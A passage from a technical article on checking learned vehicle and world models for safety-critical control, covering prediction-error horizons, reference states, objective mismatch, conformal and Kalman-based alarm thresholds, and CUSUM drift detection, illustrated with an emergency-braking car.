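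Newer models show the same variety. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on simple physical tasks. The error of one, MoSim, started low but grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed less. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a world model for simulated driving predicted the reward, a score for how well the car was driving, with an average absolute error of 0.855 after one step and 3.698 after five. It also predicted extreme penalties, such as those for collisions, more often than they occurred. Overpredicting penalties is less dangerous for a safety component than underpredicting them, but the average absolute error does not distinguish between the two. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that developers should aim for errors that stay bounded over the whole planning horizon, not just a lower one-step error.

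The test should cover the same horizon as the decision. For the brake, this is a complete stop, or 25 predicted steps. An error that levels off within that horizon does not prove the model is safe, since in most of the cases that Lambert and colleagues studied, the predictions were already useless for control by the time the error levelled off. The quantity measured also matters. In one task in *SmallWorlds*, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest. The braking car's speed error likewise falls to zero once the real and predicted cars have both stopped, but on a road that allows only 6 m/s² of deceleration, they stop 8.3 m apart.

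### What counts as the real state

The measured state used for comparison is also an estimate. In a laboratory, motion-capture cameras can track markers on a robot very precisely, but only within one room. Test cars can carry a satellite receiver with precise inertial sensors. Bou Ghosn and colleagues fitted such a unit to an Audi A6 and treated its readings as the true state, while the vehicle models received only the wheel speeds and steering angle from the car's ordinary sensors.

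A production car has only ordinary sensors, and its wheel-speed sensors are misleading in hard braking. A tyre produces braking force by slipping, so the wheel turns more slowly than the car moves. Goblirsch and colleagues simulated a tyre curve in which data up to 8% slip included the peak force. At 20 m/s and 8% slip, the wheel-speed sensor reads 18.4 m/s. As the slip builds up to that level, the reading falls by 1.6 m/s more than the car's speed does, so the car appears to brake harder than it does.

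Many machines use a state estimator such as a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state with a dynamics model and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. If the estimator uses the model under test, its estimates share some of the model's error, so comparing predictions with them understates that error. Suppose the estimator moves 20% of the way at each 0.1 s step. When the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the model predicts 8, a direct comparison with an accurate speed sensor shows an error of 0.2 m/s after one step, but the estimated speed differs from the prediction by only 0.04 m/s. This difference grows as the estimate drops further below the real speed, and it passes 0.133 m/s at the fifth step.

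Estimators also tend to be least accurate where the check is most needed. Bou Ghosn and colleagues built a Kalman filter around each of their four vehicle models and used the true errors to tune its noise settings separately for every drive. Despite this advantage, the errors in estimated sideways speed were 21 to 35% higher in hard cornering, where the models were also less accurate.

A world model's prediction is usually compared with the latent state that its encoder infers from the new image, as in Cao and Bansal's filter. The encoder and predictor are trained together, so this reference is not independent of the model. In the model that Singh rebuilt, training can reduce the prediction error by changing either the predicted latent state or the encoded one. If the encoder gave every image the same latent state, the error would be zero but the model would be useless, so the training loss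 includes a second term to prevent this.

A better reference is a physical quantity that a separate sensor measures. *LeHami* uses a probe, a small function fitted to real images that estimates the quantity from a latent state. It then applies the probe, unchanged, to the model's predictions and compares the result with the true value. A good probe score is still limited evidence. Singh accidentally tested his planner on images that looked almost the same as the training images but differed numerically. The probe still estimated the dot's position almost perfectly, but the planner did worse than random actions.

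Wang and colleagues similarly require a world model that evaluates another system to be sufficiently independent of that system, and its tests to cover the conditions in which the system will operate.

### Manoeuvres missing from the data

An accurate reference does not help if the car never performs the manoeuvre in question. Suppose rain limits the braking car to 6 m/s², and the driver has only braked gently since it started, at 2 m/s². The tyres can deliver that on a wet road as well as on a dry one. The model predicts it correctly, and the error is zero at every step, over every window and horizon. But a full stop from 20 m/s now takes

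20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m,

and the brake engages 30 m before the obstacle.

The gentle braking shows only that the road allows a deceleration of at least 2 m/s², so a stop could take 100 m. If the hardest recent braking on this surface reached 5 m/s², the car is guaranteed to stop within 40 m. To justify engaging at 30 m, the data must include braking of at least 6.67 m/s², the lowest deceleration that stops the car in that distance. An engineer therefore learns more from the hardest manoeuvre in the recent data than from the average error.

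Goblirsch and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a standard tyre formula that gives force as a function of slip. They generated noisy data from a known curve and fitted the formula to parts of it, always with the same number of data points. With data up to 2% slip, where force rises almost in proportion to slip, the fitted curve greatly overestimated the peak force. With data up to 8%, it fitted well within that range but was wrong for a fully sliding tyre. It reproduced the whole curve only with data up to 75% slip. More data from gentle braking would not have helped, because curves with many different peaks fit the low-slip data.

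Some methods estimate peak friction from low-slip data, but Goblirsch and colleagues note that researchers still question how well they work. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) compares several friction estimators in simulation, all of which need high slip. The team therefore simulated aggressive driving and expects worse results in everyday traffic. A car can also create the missing data deliberately. The system in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) varies wheel torque to estimate peak friction while still following the driver's input. A switching rule determines when this is likely to improve the estimate. The drawback is that the car has to load its tyres more heavily on a road whose grip is still unknown.

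A simpler precaution is to keep a separate record for each range of braking strength, with the number of observations and the age of the latest one. A range with no observations then appears as untested instead of appearing to have zero error.

### Vehicle models near the limit of grip

The study by Bou Ghosn and colleagues shows how much accuracy can change within one car. They drove the Audi in city traffic and on a test track, and selected 28 drives with a total of about 45 minutes. Three of their models were bicycle models, which merge the two wheels of each axle into one, with different tyre formulas. The fourth had all four wheels. All four models became less accurate in drives whose sideways acceleration exceeded about 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity. The table gives the mean absolute error after 0.02 s, in m/s:

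| Vehicle model | Forward speed, below 0.5 g | Forward speed, above 0.5 g | Sideways speed, below 0.5 g | Sideways speed, above 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, linear tyres | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Bicycle, Dugoff tyres | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Bicycle, Pacejka tyres | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Four wheels, Pacejka tyres | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

The linear tyre formula did worst because it lets the force grow with slip indefinitely. The choice of tyre formula also made more difference than the number of wheels.

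An error of 0.034 m/s over a 0.02 s step corresponds to an acceleration error of 1.7 m/s², more than the 1.33 m/s² that the braking car can tolerate. Some of this error may be noise that cancels over a longer stop, but we can't tell how much from absolute errors. The table is therefore good evidence of where the models get worse, but not of whether any of them is accurate enough for an emergency brake.

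The 0.5 g limit is specific to this car and these roads. Bou Ghosn and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the limit for the bicycle model with linear tyres at 0.4 g or 0.2 g. Another study set the limit for a simpler model at 0.5 g times the road's friction coefficient, which gives 0.3 g for a coefficient of 0.6. A neural network that estimated the car's speed from its last 50 measurements was more accurate than all four Kalman filters, but its errors also more than doubled above 0.5 g.

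The effect of a model on driving depends on the controller. Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPE*, combined three learned vehicle models with five controllers in a simulation of 1:43 scale racing cars. Two controllers, PID and RISE, only react to the car's current deviation from its reference path and speed. The other three are forms of model predictive control, which uses the model to plan 0.3 s ahead. Each combination had to complete a lap at 11 levels of disturbance, from none to severe:

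| Learned model | Error in sideways speed (m/s) | Laps completed with PID | Laps completed with RISE | Laps completed with predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPM (the researchers' own) | 0.00005 | 4 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 33 of 33 |
| DDM | 0.0004 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 21 of 33 |
| DPM | 0.125 | 8 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 15 of 33 |

With predictive control, the models rank in the same order as their accuracy in predicting sideways speed, although DDM predicted forward speed slightly better than EPM. With PID, the least accurate model completed the most laps, but most of those laps took over 12 s, compared with about 6 s for the other models. Ali and colleagues report average lap times of 5.82 s for EPM and 12.99 s for DPM with one of the predictive controllers. They count every failed lap as 15 s, so the gap mostly reflects failures. The three laps DPM completed with that controller took 7.0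 to 8.1 s.

The comparison has a serious limitation because the learned model also served as the simulated car. Each row of the table therefore describes a different car, and some may be harder to drive. This must be why the rows differ even with PID and RISE, which don't use a model for prediction. In a smaller experiment that is closer to the situation of a real machine, Ali and colleagues kept EPM as the simulated car and gave the predictive controller a different model. The car then strayed further from its path and crossed the edge of the track, particularly in tight bends.

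### Accurate models and poor control

A lower prediction error does not guarantee better control. Developers train the model to predict accurately but use it for control, a problem researchers call objective mismatch. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. Models that predicted data from expert runs more accurately tended to produce more reward when used for control. Accuracy on data from the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship to reward.

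An optimiser then adjusted the last layer of one of the cart models, about 1% of the model's parameters, to reduce the reward without making the one-step predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. Plans made with the original and altered models looked alike except around one moment, where a small change in the prediction led to a very different action. An average over thousands of steps can easily hide an error like this.

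Prediction error can be a poor guide to how well a model works for planning. Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed work on this problem in 2023 in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and newer world models still have it. *DDP-WM* (2026) compares a full model with a simplified version on a task in which a robot pushes a block. After five steps, the full model's predictions had an average of 361 wrong pixels and the simplified model's had 427, but planning succeeded in 98% of runs with the full model and 62% with the simplified one. Singh compared three versions of his world model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions did better for nearby goals. For distant goals, the least accurate version did best by far, and the other two ended up farther from the goal than random actions would have taken them. This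 was a toy task with one training run per version, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen.

Measuring prediction error over longer rollouts reduces its mismatch with planning success but does not remove it. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compares models with similar average errors over five steps and finds that their success rates still differ, and that which model does better varies by task. Other offline measures may do better. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) computes a "plannable range" from recorded data and uses it to predict whether a planner will succeed at least 95% of the time or at most 30%. The prediction was right for seven of eight new tasks.

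Lambert and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch in training by giving more weight to states near the best known path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the path in advance. For a safety component, the important states are those with a safety value close to zero, where a small error can change the decision. An engineer can also measure the error in the decision itself. For each full stop in the log, the software calculates the distance at which the brake would have engaged and compares it with the distance the car needed to stop. On the wet road, the brake engages at 30 m but the car needs 33.3 m, so the brake engages 3.3 m too late.

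## Setting the threshold from calibration data

The threshold is the value of the error statistic at which the system reduces its reliance on the model. It has to be above the errors that noise produces even with a good model, or the system will raise frequent false alarms. It also has to be far enough below the tolerance that noise can't hide a dangerous error. Sometimes no value meets both conditions.

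### When no threshold works

In the braking car, sensor noise alone gives the one-step error a spread of about 0.07 m/s. Suppose an engineer accepts false alarms in 1% of checks and wants to catch an error as large as the tolerance in 99% of them. If the noise follows a bell curve, it exceeds 0.165 m/s in 1% of checks. The threshold therefore has to be at least 0.165 m/s, and also at least 0.165 m/s below the tolerance. The one-step tolerance is only 0.133 m/s, so no threshold will do. Over several steps of full braking, the model's error adds up while the noise stays the same:

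| Steps compared | Tolerance | Lowest usable threshold | Highest usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 m/s | 0.165 m/s | none |
| 2 | 0.267 m/s | 0.165 m/s | 0.10 m/s (too low) |
| 3 | 0.40 m/s | 0.165 m/s | 0.235 m/s |
| 10 | 1.33 m/s | 0.165 m/s | 1.17 m/s |

Three steps are enough. With a threshold of 0.2 m/s, halfway between zero and the three-step tolerance, the check gives a false alarm only 0.23% of the time and misses an error at the tolerance equally rarely. However, the car has to brake hard for 0.3 s before the check gives a result.

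If the engineer needs an answer after one step, a one-step threshold would be possible with speed-reading noise of 0.02 m/s instead of 0.05 m/s, a margin of 17.5 m instead of 5 m, or a lower speed, since the one-step tolerance at 10 m/s is 0.356 m/s. If none of these is acceptable, the brake shouldn't rely on the model and has to assume poor grip instead. Raising the threshold above the tolerance would stop the false alarms, but the check would then accept errors that cause a collision.

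The upper limit comes from the safety component. The lower limit comes from data, and engineers have two main ways to find it.

### Assuming a noise model

The standard test of a Kalman filter's predictions uses the normalised innovation squared, which is the squared error in a predicted sensor reading divided by the expected variance of that error. The filter calculates this variance from the uncertainty of its state estimate and the noise of the sensor. For a single sensor, the statistic should average 1. If the errors are Gaussian, average zero and are independent over time, it follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases and 6.63 in 1%. For m readings at once, with error vector e and expected covariance matrix S, the statistic is eᵀS⁻¹e and the distribution has m degrees of freedom.

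*Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) describes this test and a second one that uses the error in the estimated state. The second test needs the true state, so engineers usually run it in simulation. The first needs only sensor readings, so it also works while the machine is running.

For the braking car, the expected variance is 0.005, the sum of the variances of the two speed readings. An error exactly at the tolerance gives 0.133²/0.005 = 3.6, which passes even the 5% test. The cut-off depends only on the noise, so the engineer still has to compare it with the tolerance. Squaring removes the sign, so a car that brakes much better than predicted also fails. For a one-sided check, the software can divide the unsquared error by its expected standard deviation and compare the result with 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate or 2.33 for 1%.

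The statistic varies widely from one check to the next, so the software can average it over a window. According to *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020), K times the average over K checks follows a chi-square distribution with Km degrees of freedom. For ten checks with one sensor, the average should lie between 0.32 and 2.05 in 95% of windows. An average above this range means that the filter is overconfident, because the real errors are larger than it calculates, and an average below it means that the filter is underconfident. In the braking car, a constant error at the tolerance would raise the expected average from 1 to 4.6.

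The window test assumes independent errors, but in the braking car each one-step error shares a speed reading with the next. As a result, the ten-check average varies about 20% more than it would under the chi-square distribution. Using only every other step avoids this but discards half the data. The errors may also not be Gaussian. For example, if 2% of readings have three times the usual noise, errors beyond three standard deviations occur in 0.9% of checks instead of 0.27%.

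Tuning is a more serious weakness. Engineers rarely know the expected variance exactly, and Chen and colleagues note that engineers often adjust the noise settings to cope with model errors. Their paper automates the search for settings that pass the consistency tests. This is reasonable for estimating a state, since the noise settings should reflect the model's error, but it can be harmful in a safety check. On the wet road, the braking model's error is 0.2 m/s per step, and the statistic is 8. If someone raises the expected variance from 0.005 to 0.0105, the statistic falls to 3.8 and the same error passes the test, even though the car still hits the obstacle.

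Many filters also discard readings that are too far from the prediction, because these often come from a faulty sensor. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) explains that the usual interpretation of the average is invalid for the readings that remain. If a filter for one sensor discards every reading with a statistic above 3.84, the remaining statistics average 0.76 when the filter is perfectly tuned, which makes it look underconfident. When the real variance is twice the expected one, they average 0.99 and the filter looks perfectly tuned. The check therefore has to use all readings, including those the filter rejects.

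### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold directly from recorded errors, without a noise model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version. The engineer collects n errors from calibration data, which are real recordings kept out of training, and chooses α, the rate at which new errors may exceed the threshold. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, this is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest error.

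The proof starts by sorting the next error together with the 199 recorded ones, from smallest to largest. If the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 191st or higher, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. This holds for any distribution of errors and any model, however inaccurate.

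A lower rate α requires more errors in the calibration set. For α = 0.01, the formula gives a rank of at most n only if n is at least 99, and when n is exactly 99, the threshold is the largest error. For α = 0.001, n must be at least 999.

These minimum numbers give unreliable thresholds. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so with any one set, the true rate at which new errors exceed the threshold can be higher or lower than α. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this rate. With 199 errors and α = 0.05, it lies between about 3% and 8% for nine sets out of ten. With 99 errors and α = 0.01, it is above 2%, twice the intended rate, for about one set in seven. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which typically gives a true rate between 0.5% and 1.6% for α = 0.01.

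The engineer also chooses which error to sort. For the brake, this should be the signed error, so that stops that go better than predicted don't raise the threshold. If the model estimates its own uncertainty, the software can divide each error by that estimate, which makes the threshold stricter where the model is normally accurate and looser elsewhere. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is poor, but the thresholds are then less useful.

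The guarantee covers only the average over all situations. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups of people that make up 90% and 10% of the cases. A method that is always right for the large group and always wrong for the small one still reaches 90% coverage. The earlier log has the same problem, because only 2% of its steps are full braking, where the error is 0.2 m/s. With α = 0.05, the threshold reflects only ordinary driving, so every emergency stop sets off the alarm. With α = 0.01, the threshold is 0.2 m/s, which is above the tolerance, so the check accepts the braking error even though it is too large.

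Separate calibration for each group solves this, provided that each has enough data. The log contains only 20 steps of full braking, and the lowest rate that 20 errors can support is 1/21, or 4.8%. The threshold for full braking would still be 0.2 m/s, but the engineer could now compare it with the tolerance and see that the model isn't good enough for this manoeuvre. Conformal prediction measures how the model has performed, and can't make a model safe if it was already wrong in the calibration data.

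Exchangeability also limits where the data may come from. Errors recorded with a precise satellite receiver on a test car would give a threshold too low for a production car with noisier sensors. Summer recordings don't support a guarantee for winter, and new tyres or software can invalidate a threshold.

### Calibrating per step or per trajectory

Ten checks a second make 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would produce 360 false alarms an hour even with a good model. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, the engineer needs a rate of one in 36 million checks, which requires at least 36 million calibration errors, or 1,000 hours of recordings. In general, the recordings have to last at least as long as the intended time between false alarms.

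Even that many errors may not be enough, because errors from the same stop are not independent. They share the same road, tyres and load, so 1,000 errors from 40 stops may contain little more information than 40 errors. For the same reason, the alarm rate per step is not enough to calculate the chance of an alarm during a whole stop. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one alarm in a 25-step stop is 22% if the steps are independent, but it could be anything from 1% to 25% if they are not.

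An engineer who wants a limit for the whole stop can divide the permitted rate among the steps. A 5% limit over 25 steps allows 0.2% for each, which requires at least 499 recorded stops. A usually simpler method is to apply the conformal rule to the largest error from each stop, which requires at least 19 stops for a 5% rate. With 199 stops, the threshold is the 190th smallest of these errors, and the probability of any alarm during a new stop is at most 5%.

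This threshold is higher than a per-step one because the largest of many errors is usually larger than a typical one. With noise alone, it would be about 0.20 m/s for both one-step and three-step errors. That is well above the one-step tolerance of 0.133 m/s but below the three-step tolerance of 0.40 m/s, so the three-step check also works for whole stops.

These methods limit false alarms, but they don't limit the probability of missing a bad model, because the calibration data may contain no dangerous errors. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, calibrated on failures instead. They simulated an aircraft that taxied along a runway and used a neural network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and its estimates became much worse in heavy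 weather. These are perception errors, but the calibration works the same way for dynamics errors. The controller could tolerate errors of up to 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading.

The aircraft couldn't measure these errors while taxiing, so the monitor used an anomaly score based on how badly a second network reconstructed the camera image. For calibration, the researchers recorded 100 runs with the true position available. In each run where the error passed the limit, they noted the anomaly score when it first did so. The monitor has to raise the alarm by that moment, so one score per run is enough to give a guarantee for the whole run. If 19 runs contain a failure, the monitor can use the lowest of their 19 scores as the alarm threshold. A new failure has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of scoring below all of them.

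In 900 test runs, the share of failures that the monitor missed stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. At a permitted risk of 5%, there were almost no false alarms. At 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, although it would have done so in over 80% of the runs the monitor interrupted. The guarantee weakens if the weather or the controller differs from the calibration runs. Sinha and colleagues also note that a higher error limit forces the controller to be more cautious all the time, while a lower one makes the aircraft stop more often.

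For the braking car, this method would require recorded stops on roads where the model is dangerously wrong. A manufacturer can produce them on a wet test track, but a guarantee based on data from wet asphalt doesn't cover ice.

### Adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold becomes outdated when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust it after every new error. Their method keeps a current level αₜ and uses the (1 − αₜ) quantile of recorded errors as the threshold. After each check it applies the rule

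αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss (an error above the threshold) and 0 after a hit.

With a target miss rate of 0.2, a step size of 0.05 and a starting level of 0.2, a miss changes the level to 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16, which raises the threshold from the 80th to the 84th percentile of the recorded errors. A hit would instead change the level to 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.21 and lower the threshold to the 79th percentile. One miss lowers the level by as much as four hits raise it, so the level can stay steady over many checks only if one check in five is a miss, which is the target rate.

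This leads to a guarantee that needs no exchangeability. After T checks, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting level. In the example, this is 17/T. After 1,000 checks, or 100 seconds, between 18.3% and 21.7% of the checks have been misses, whatever happened on the road. After 25 checks, the length of a full stop, the limit is 0.68, which is too loose to be of any use.

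A larger step size makes the threshold respond faster but also makes it fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments on predicting the daily volatility of share prices. With a fixed level, the method missed its 90% target badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to it. Gibbs and Candès measured this over periods of about two trading years, whereas a car has to react within a few tenths of a second.

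The guarantee covers only the overall miss rate, not the chance of a miss at any single moment. Every emergency stop could begin with several misses in a row, and the overall rate would still be 20% if ordinary driving had few enough misses. Even a useless rule can meet the guarantee. If the threshold is infinite for four checks out of five and below every possible error for the fifth, exactly 20% of checks are misses, however good or bad the model is.

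The adaptive method can produce infinite thresholds. If the level starts at 0.2, five misses in a row bring it down to 0, where the threshold is the largest recorded error. A sixth miss brings it to −0.04. No quantile corresponds to a negative level, so the method sets the threshold to infinity until hits bring the level back up to 0. The proof of the guarantee depends on the infinite threshold because it rules out further misses.

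### Why an adaptive threshold needs a cap

An adaptive threshold can grow until it accepts a dangerous model. Suppose the braking car stores its last 100 errors, all below 0.12 m/s, and uses the same target and step size as before. The road becomes wet, and under full braking every new error is 0.2 m/s. The first five errors are misses, and the level falls to 0. The threshold is now the largest stored error, 0.2 m/s, so every later error counts as a hit. The alarm stops after half a second, although the model's error still exceeds the tolerance.

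The method is designed to keep the miss rate at the target, so the long-run miss rate can't show whether the model is good or bad. The adaptive threshold rises when the model's errors grow, so the software should compare it with a fixed cap. When the threshold reaches the cap, the software should close the gate, meaning that it stops relying on the model.

The cap on the threshold should be based on the tolerance. For three-step errors in the braking car, it should be at most 0.235 m/s, the highest threshold that still catches 99% of errors at the tolerance. Once the threshold reaches the cap, the method can't raise it further to prevent misses, so the long-run guarantee no longer holds. A growing share of misses is then the correct result for a model that has become too inaccurate.

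Cao and Bansal also cap the adaptive radius in their world-model filter, but they derive the cap from past errors over whole trajectories. They use it to keep the search away from latent states that may not correspond to anything real. Such a cap limits needless caution, but it doesn't show that the safety component can tolerate an error of that size, so the engineer has to check this separately.

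### From error quantiles to a safe region

Error quantiles can also show whether a planned manoeuvre is safe. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) predict a whole trajectory with a learned model and draw a region around each predicted state. They set the size of each region from calibration errors at the same step of the rollout. The trajectory passes if no region touches an unsafe state. In the braking car example, the model predicts a stop after 25 m, and the obstacle is 30 m away. If the calibrated error in stopping distance is 4 m, the car should stop between 21 and 29 m, so the trajectory passes. With an error of 6 m, the region would extend to 31 m and the trajectory would fail.

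The regions have to hold for all steps together, and Ma and colleagues compare two ways to ensure this. One divides the permitted rate among the steps. The other multiplies the error at each step by a weight and calibrates the largest weighted error in each trajectory, with weights chosen to keep the regions small. Without weights, every step would have the same radius, which would make the early regions unnecessarily large because rollout errors usually grow. In most of the experiments, the two methods gave almost the same result because the errors in the trained systems changed little over time. For a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, dividing the rate worked slightly better.

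When training the model, they also give more weight to errors in the parts of the state that the safety limits depend on. They train the controller with a reward for keeping the regions small and away from unsafe states. These changes improved the guarantees but sometimes reduced task performance.

The experiments covered seven simulated settings, including a cart that balances a pole, a car that follows a lane, and several drones. Each setting used 1,000 trajectories for calibration and another 2,000 to count how many starting states passed, with a permitted error rate of 10% per trajectory. On the cart, the new method had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had one beyond 20 steps, or one second. Two comparison methods did as well as the new method on the drones, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place.

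The guarantee is a lower limit on the probability that a whole trajectory is safe:

(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

Here p is the share of the N test trajectories that pass, α is the permitted error rate, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower limit is only 83% even if every trajectory passes. The real probability may be much higher, but the calculation can't rule out a failure rate of one in six. An emergency brake would need a much smaller α and far more data.

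The theorem also assumes that the 10% error rate holds for every starting state separately, whereas conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over all of them. A slightly weaker formula avoids this assumption by subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α. Before the allowance for δ, this gives 87.0% instead of 87.3% if 97% of starting states pass, and 40% instead of 45% if only half pass, so the assumption matters most for controllers that perform badly.

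Ma and colleagues also assume that the controller knows the exact state, and they call this the most important open problem. In a real car, the starting speed and the distance to the obstacle are measured, so they can be wrong. If the distance reading is 2 m too high, a car that should have stopped 1 m before the obstacle hits it, even though the predicted stopping distance was within its calibrated range.

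## Telling drift from noise, sensor faults and tampering

Drift is a lasting change in the real system or its surroundings that makes an accurate model inaccurate. Drift may add only a little to each prediction error, so a threshold on individual errors can miss it for a long time. A detector that adds up evidence over many steps finds smaller changes, but its alarm doesn't identify the cause. For example, a wet road, a weak brake pump and a faulty speed sensor can all make a braking car seem to slow down less than predicted.

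### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Rain causes abrupt drift. When the braking car moves from a dry road onto a wet one that allows only 6 m/s² of deceleration, the error under full braking jumps from zero to 0.2 m/s per step. In *SL1-Simplex* (2020), Mao, Gu and colleagues point out that vehicle dynamics depend so strongly on the surface that a single model built in advance can't describe both asphalt and snow. Even a set of stored models may not cover conditions such as the 2019 snow squall in New York, which they give as an example.

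Tyre wear causes gradual drift. If it reduces the car's braking by 0.1 m/s² a month, the tolerance of 1.33 m/s² is used up after about 13 months. A detector that compares each month with the previous one would never find a change larger than 0.1 m/s². It must therefore compare new measurements with fixed reference data from when engineers last confirmed the model.

Load causes recurring drift. If the brakes rather than the tyres limit the braking force, the same brake pressure slows a heavier car less. A 1,500 kg car that brakes at 8 m/s² when empty reaches only 8/1.2 = 6.67 m/s² with 300 kg of passengers and luggage, which is the limit at 20 m/s. The model's error disappears when the car is unloaded and returns with the next full load, so the log should record each stop's conditions as well as the error.

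### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for detecting small but lasting shifts. It comes from industrial quality control, where E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The software keeps a running score S and updates it at every step:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

Here z is the signed error, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and k is an allowance that the software subtracts each time. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h.

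With a good model, z averages zero, so subtracting k at each step pulls S down on average and keeps it close to zero. If drift shifts the errors by d standard deviations and d is larger than k, S grows by about d − k per step. Without the floor at zero, S would keep falling during normal driving and would have to climb back after a change, which would delay detection.

For the braking car, suppose that noise gives the one-step error a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, that the errors are independent, and that k is 0.5. (Two speed readings with noise of about 0.035 m/s each would produce this spread, but neighbouring errors would share a reading and so would not be independent.) On the wet road, the error of 0.2 m/s is four standard deviations. Without noise, S rises from zero by 3.5 per step and passes an alarm limit of 10 on the third step. With an error exactly at the tolerance, 0.133 m/s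 or 2.67 standard deviations, S passes the limit on the fifth step.

The limit h sets the balance between false alarms and delay. Siegmund's approximation, which Chen, Yang and Yao (2018) restate in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, gives the average number of steps until an alarm. With b = h + 1.166 and Δ = d − k, it is

(e^(−2Δb) − 1 + 2Δb)/(2Δ²).

With no shift and k = 0.5, this becomes 2(e^b − 1 − b). For h = 5 the result is 938 steps, or 94 seconds. The table gives the average times for three limits:

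| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Time to detect an error at the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 s | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 10 | 3.9 hours | 2.0 s | 0.5 s |
| 15 | 24 days | 3.0 s | 0.7 s |

Raising the alarm threshold h by 5 makes false alarms about 150 times rarer and delays the detection of a dangerous error by only about 0.2 s. A threshold applied to each error separately does much worse. It would have to be set at 4.34 standard deviations to give only one false alarm every 3.9 hours, and an error at the tolerance would then take 2.1 s on average to trigger it.

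The approximation is accurate enough for this purpose. For k = 0.5 and h = 3, it gives 118.6 steps between false alarms, while the help page for *xcusum.arl*, a function for the statistics program R, lists a numerical result of 117.4. Chen, Yang and Yao checked the formula by simulation and report a difference of at most 2%, but their tables contain larger differences for large shifts. At three standard deviations and a low limit, the formula gives 1.78 steps and the simulation gives 1.99. For the braking car, an error of this size would add about 0.02 s.

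In the simulations, however, the time to a false alarm varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as its mean. With an average of 3.9 hours, the chance of a false alarm within the first hour is therefore still about 22%.

### When the errors are correlated

When data are independent and the distributions before and after a change are known, no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case detection delay than CUSUM. But real errors often depend on earlier ones, and *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many studies in which charts designed for independent data were seriously misleading on correlated data.

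A gust of wind or a short slope can push the braking car's error in the same direction for several steps. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, noise adds up much faster, and the average time between false alarms at a limit of h = 10 drops from 3.9 hours to about a minute, by a rough calculation. Noise from shared speed readings, by contrast, nearly cancels in the sum, so a limit of 10 would be much higher than the noise requires.

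Engineers can avoid both mistakes by setting h from recordings instead of from a formula. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this for a weather warning system that runs a one-sided CUSUM on a neural network's errors, which are skewed as well as correlated. The method resamples event-free segments of weather data and adjusts h until the average time to a false alarm reaches the target. For the car, an engineer should resample whole stops, because shuffling single steps would destroy the correlation.

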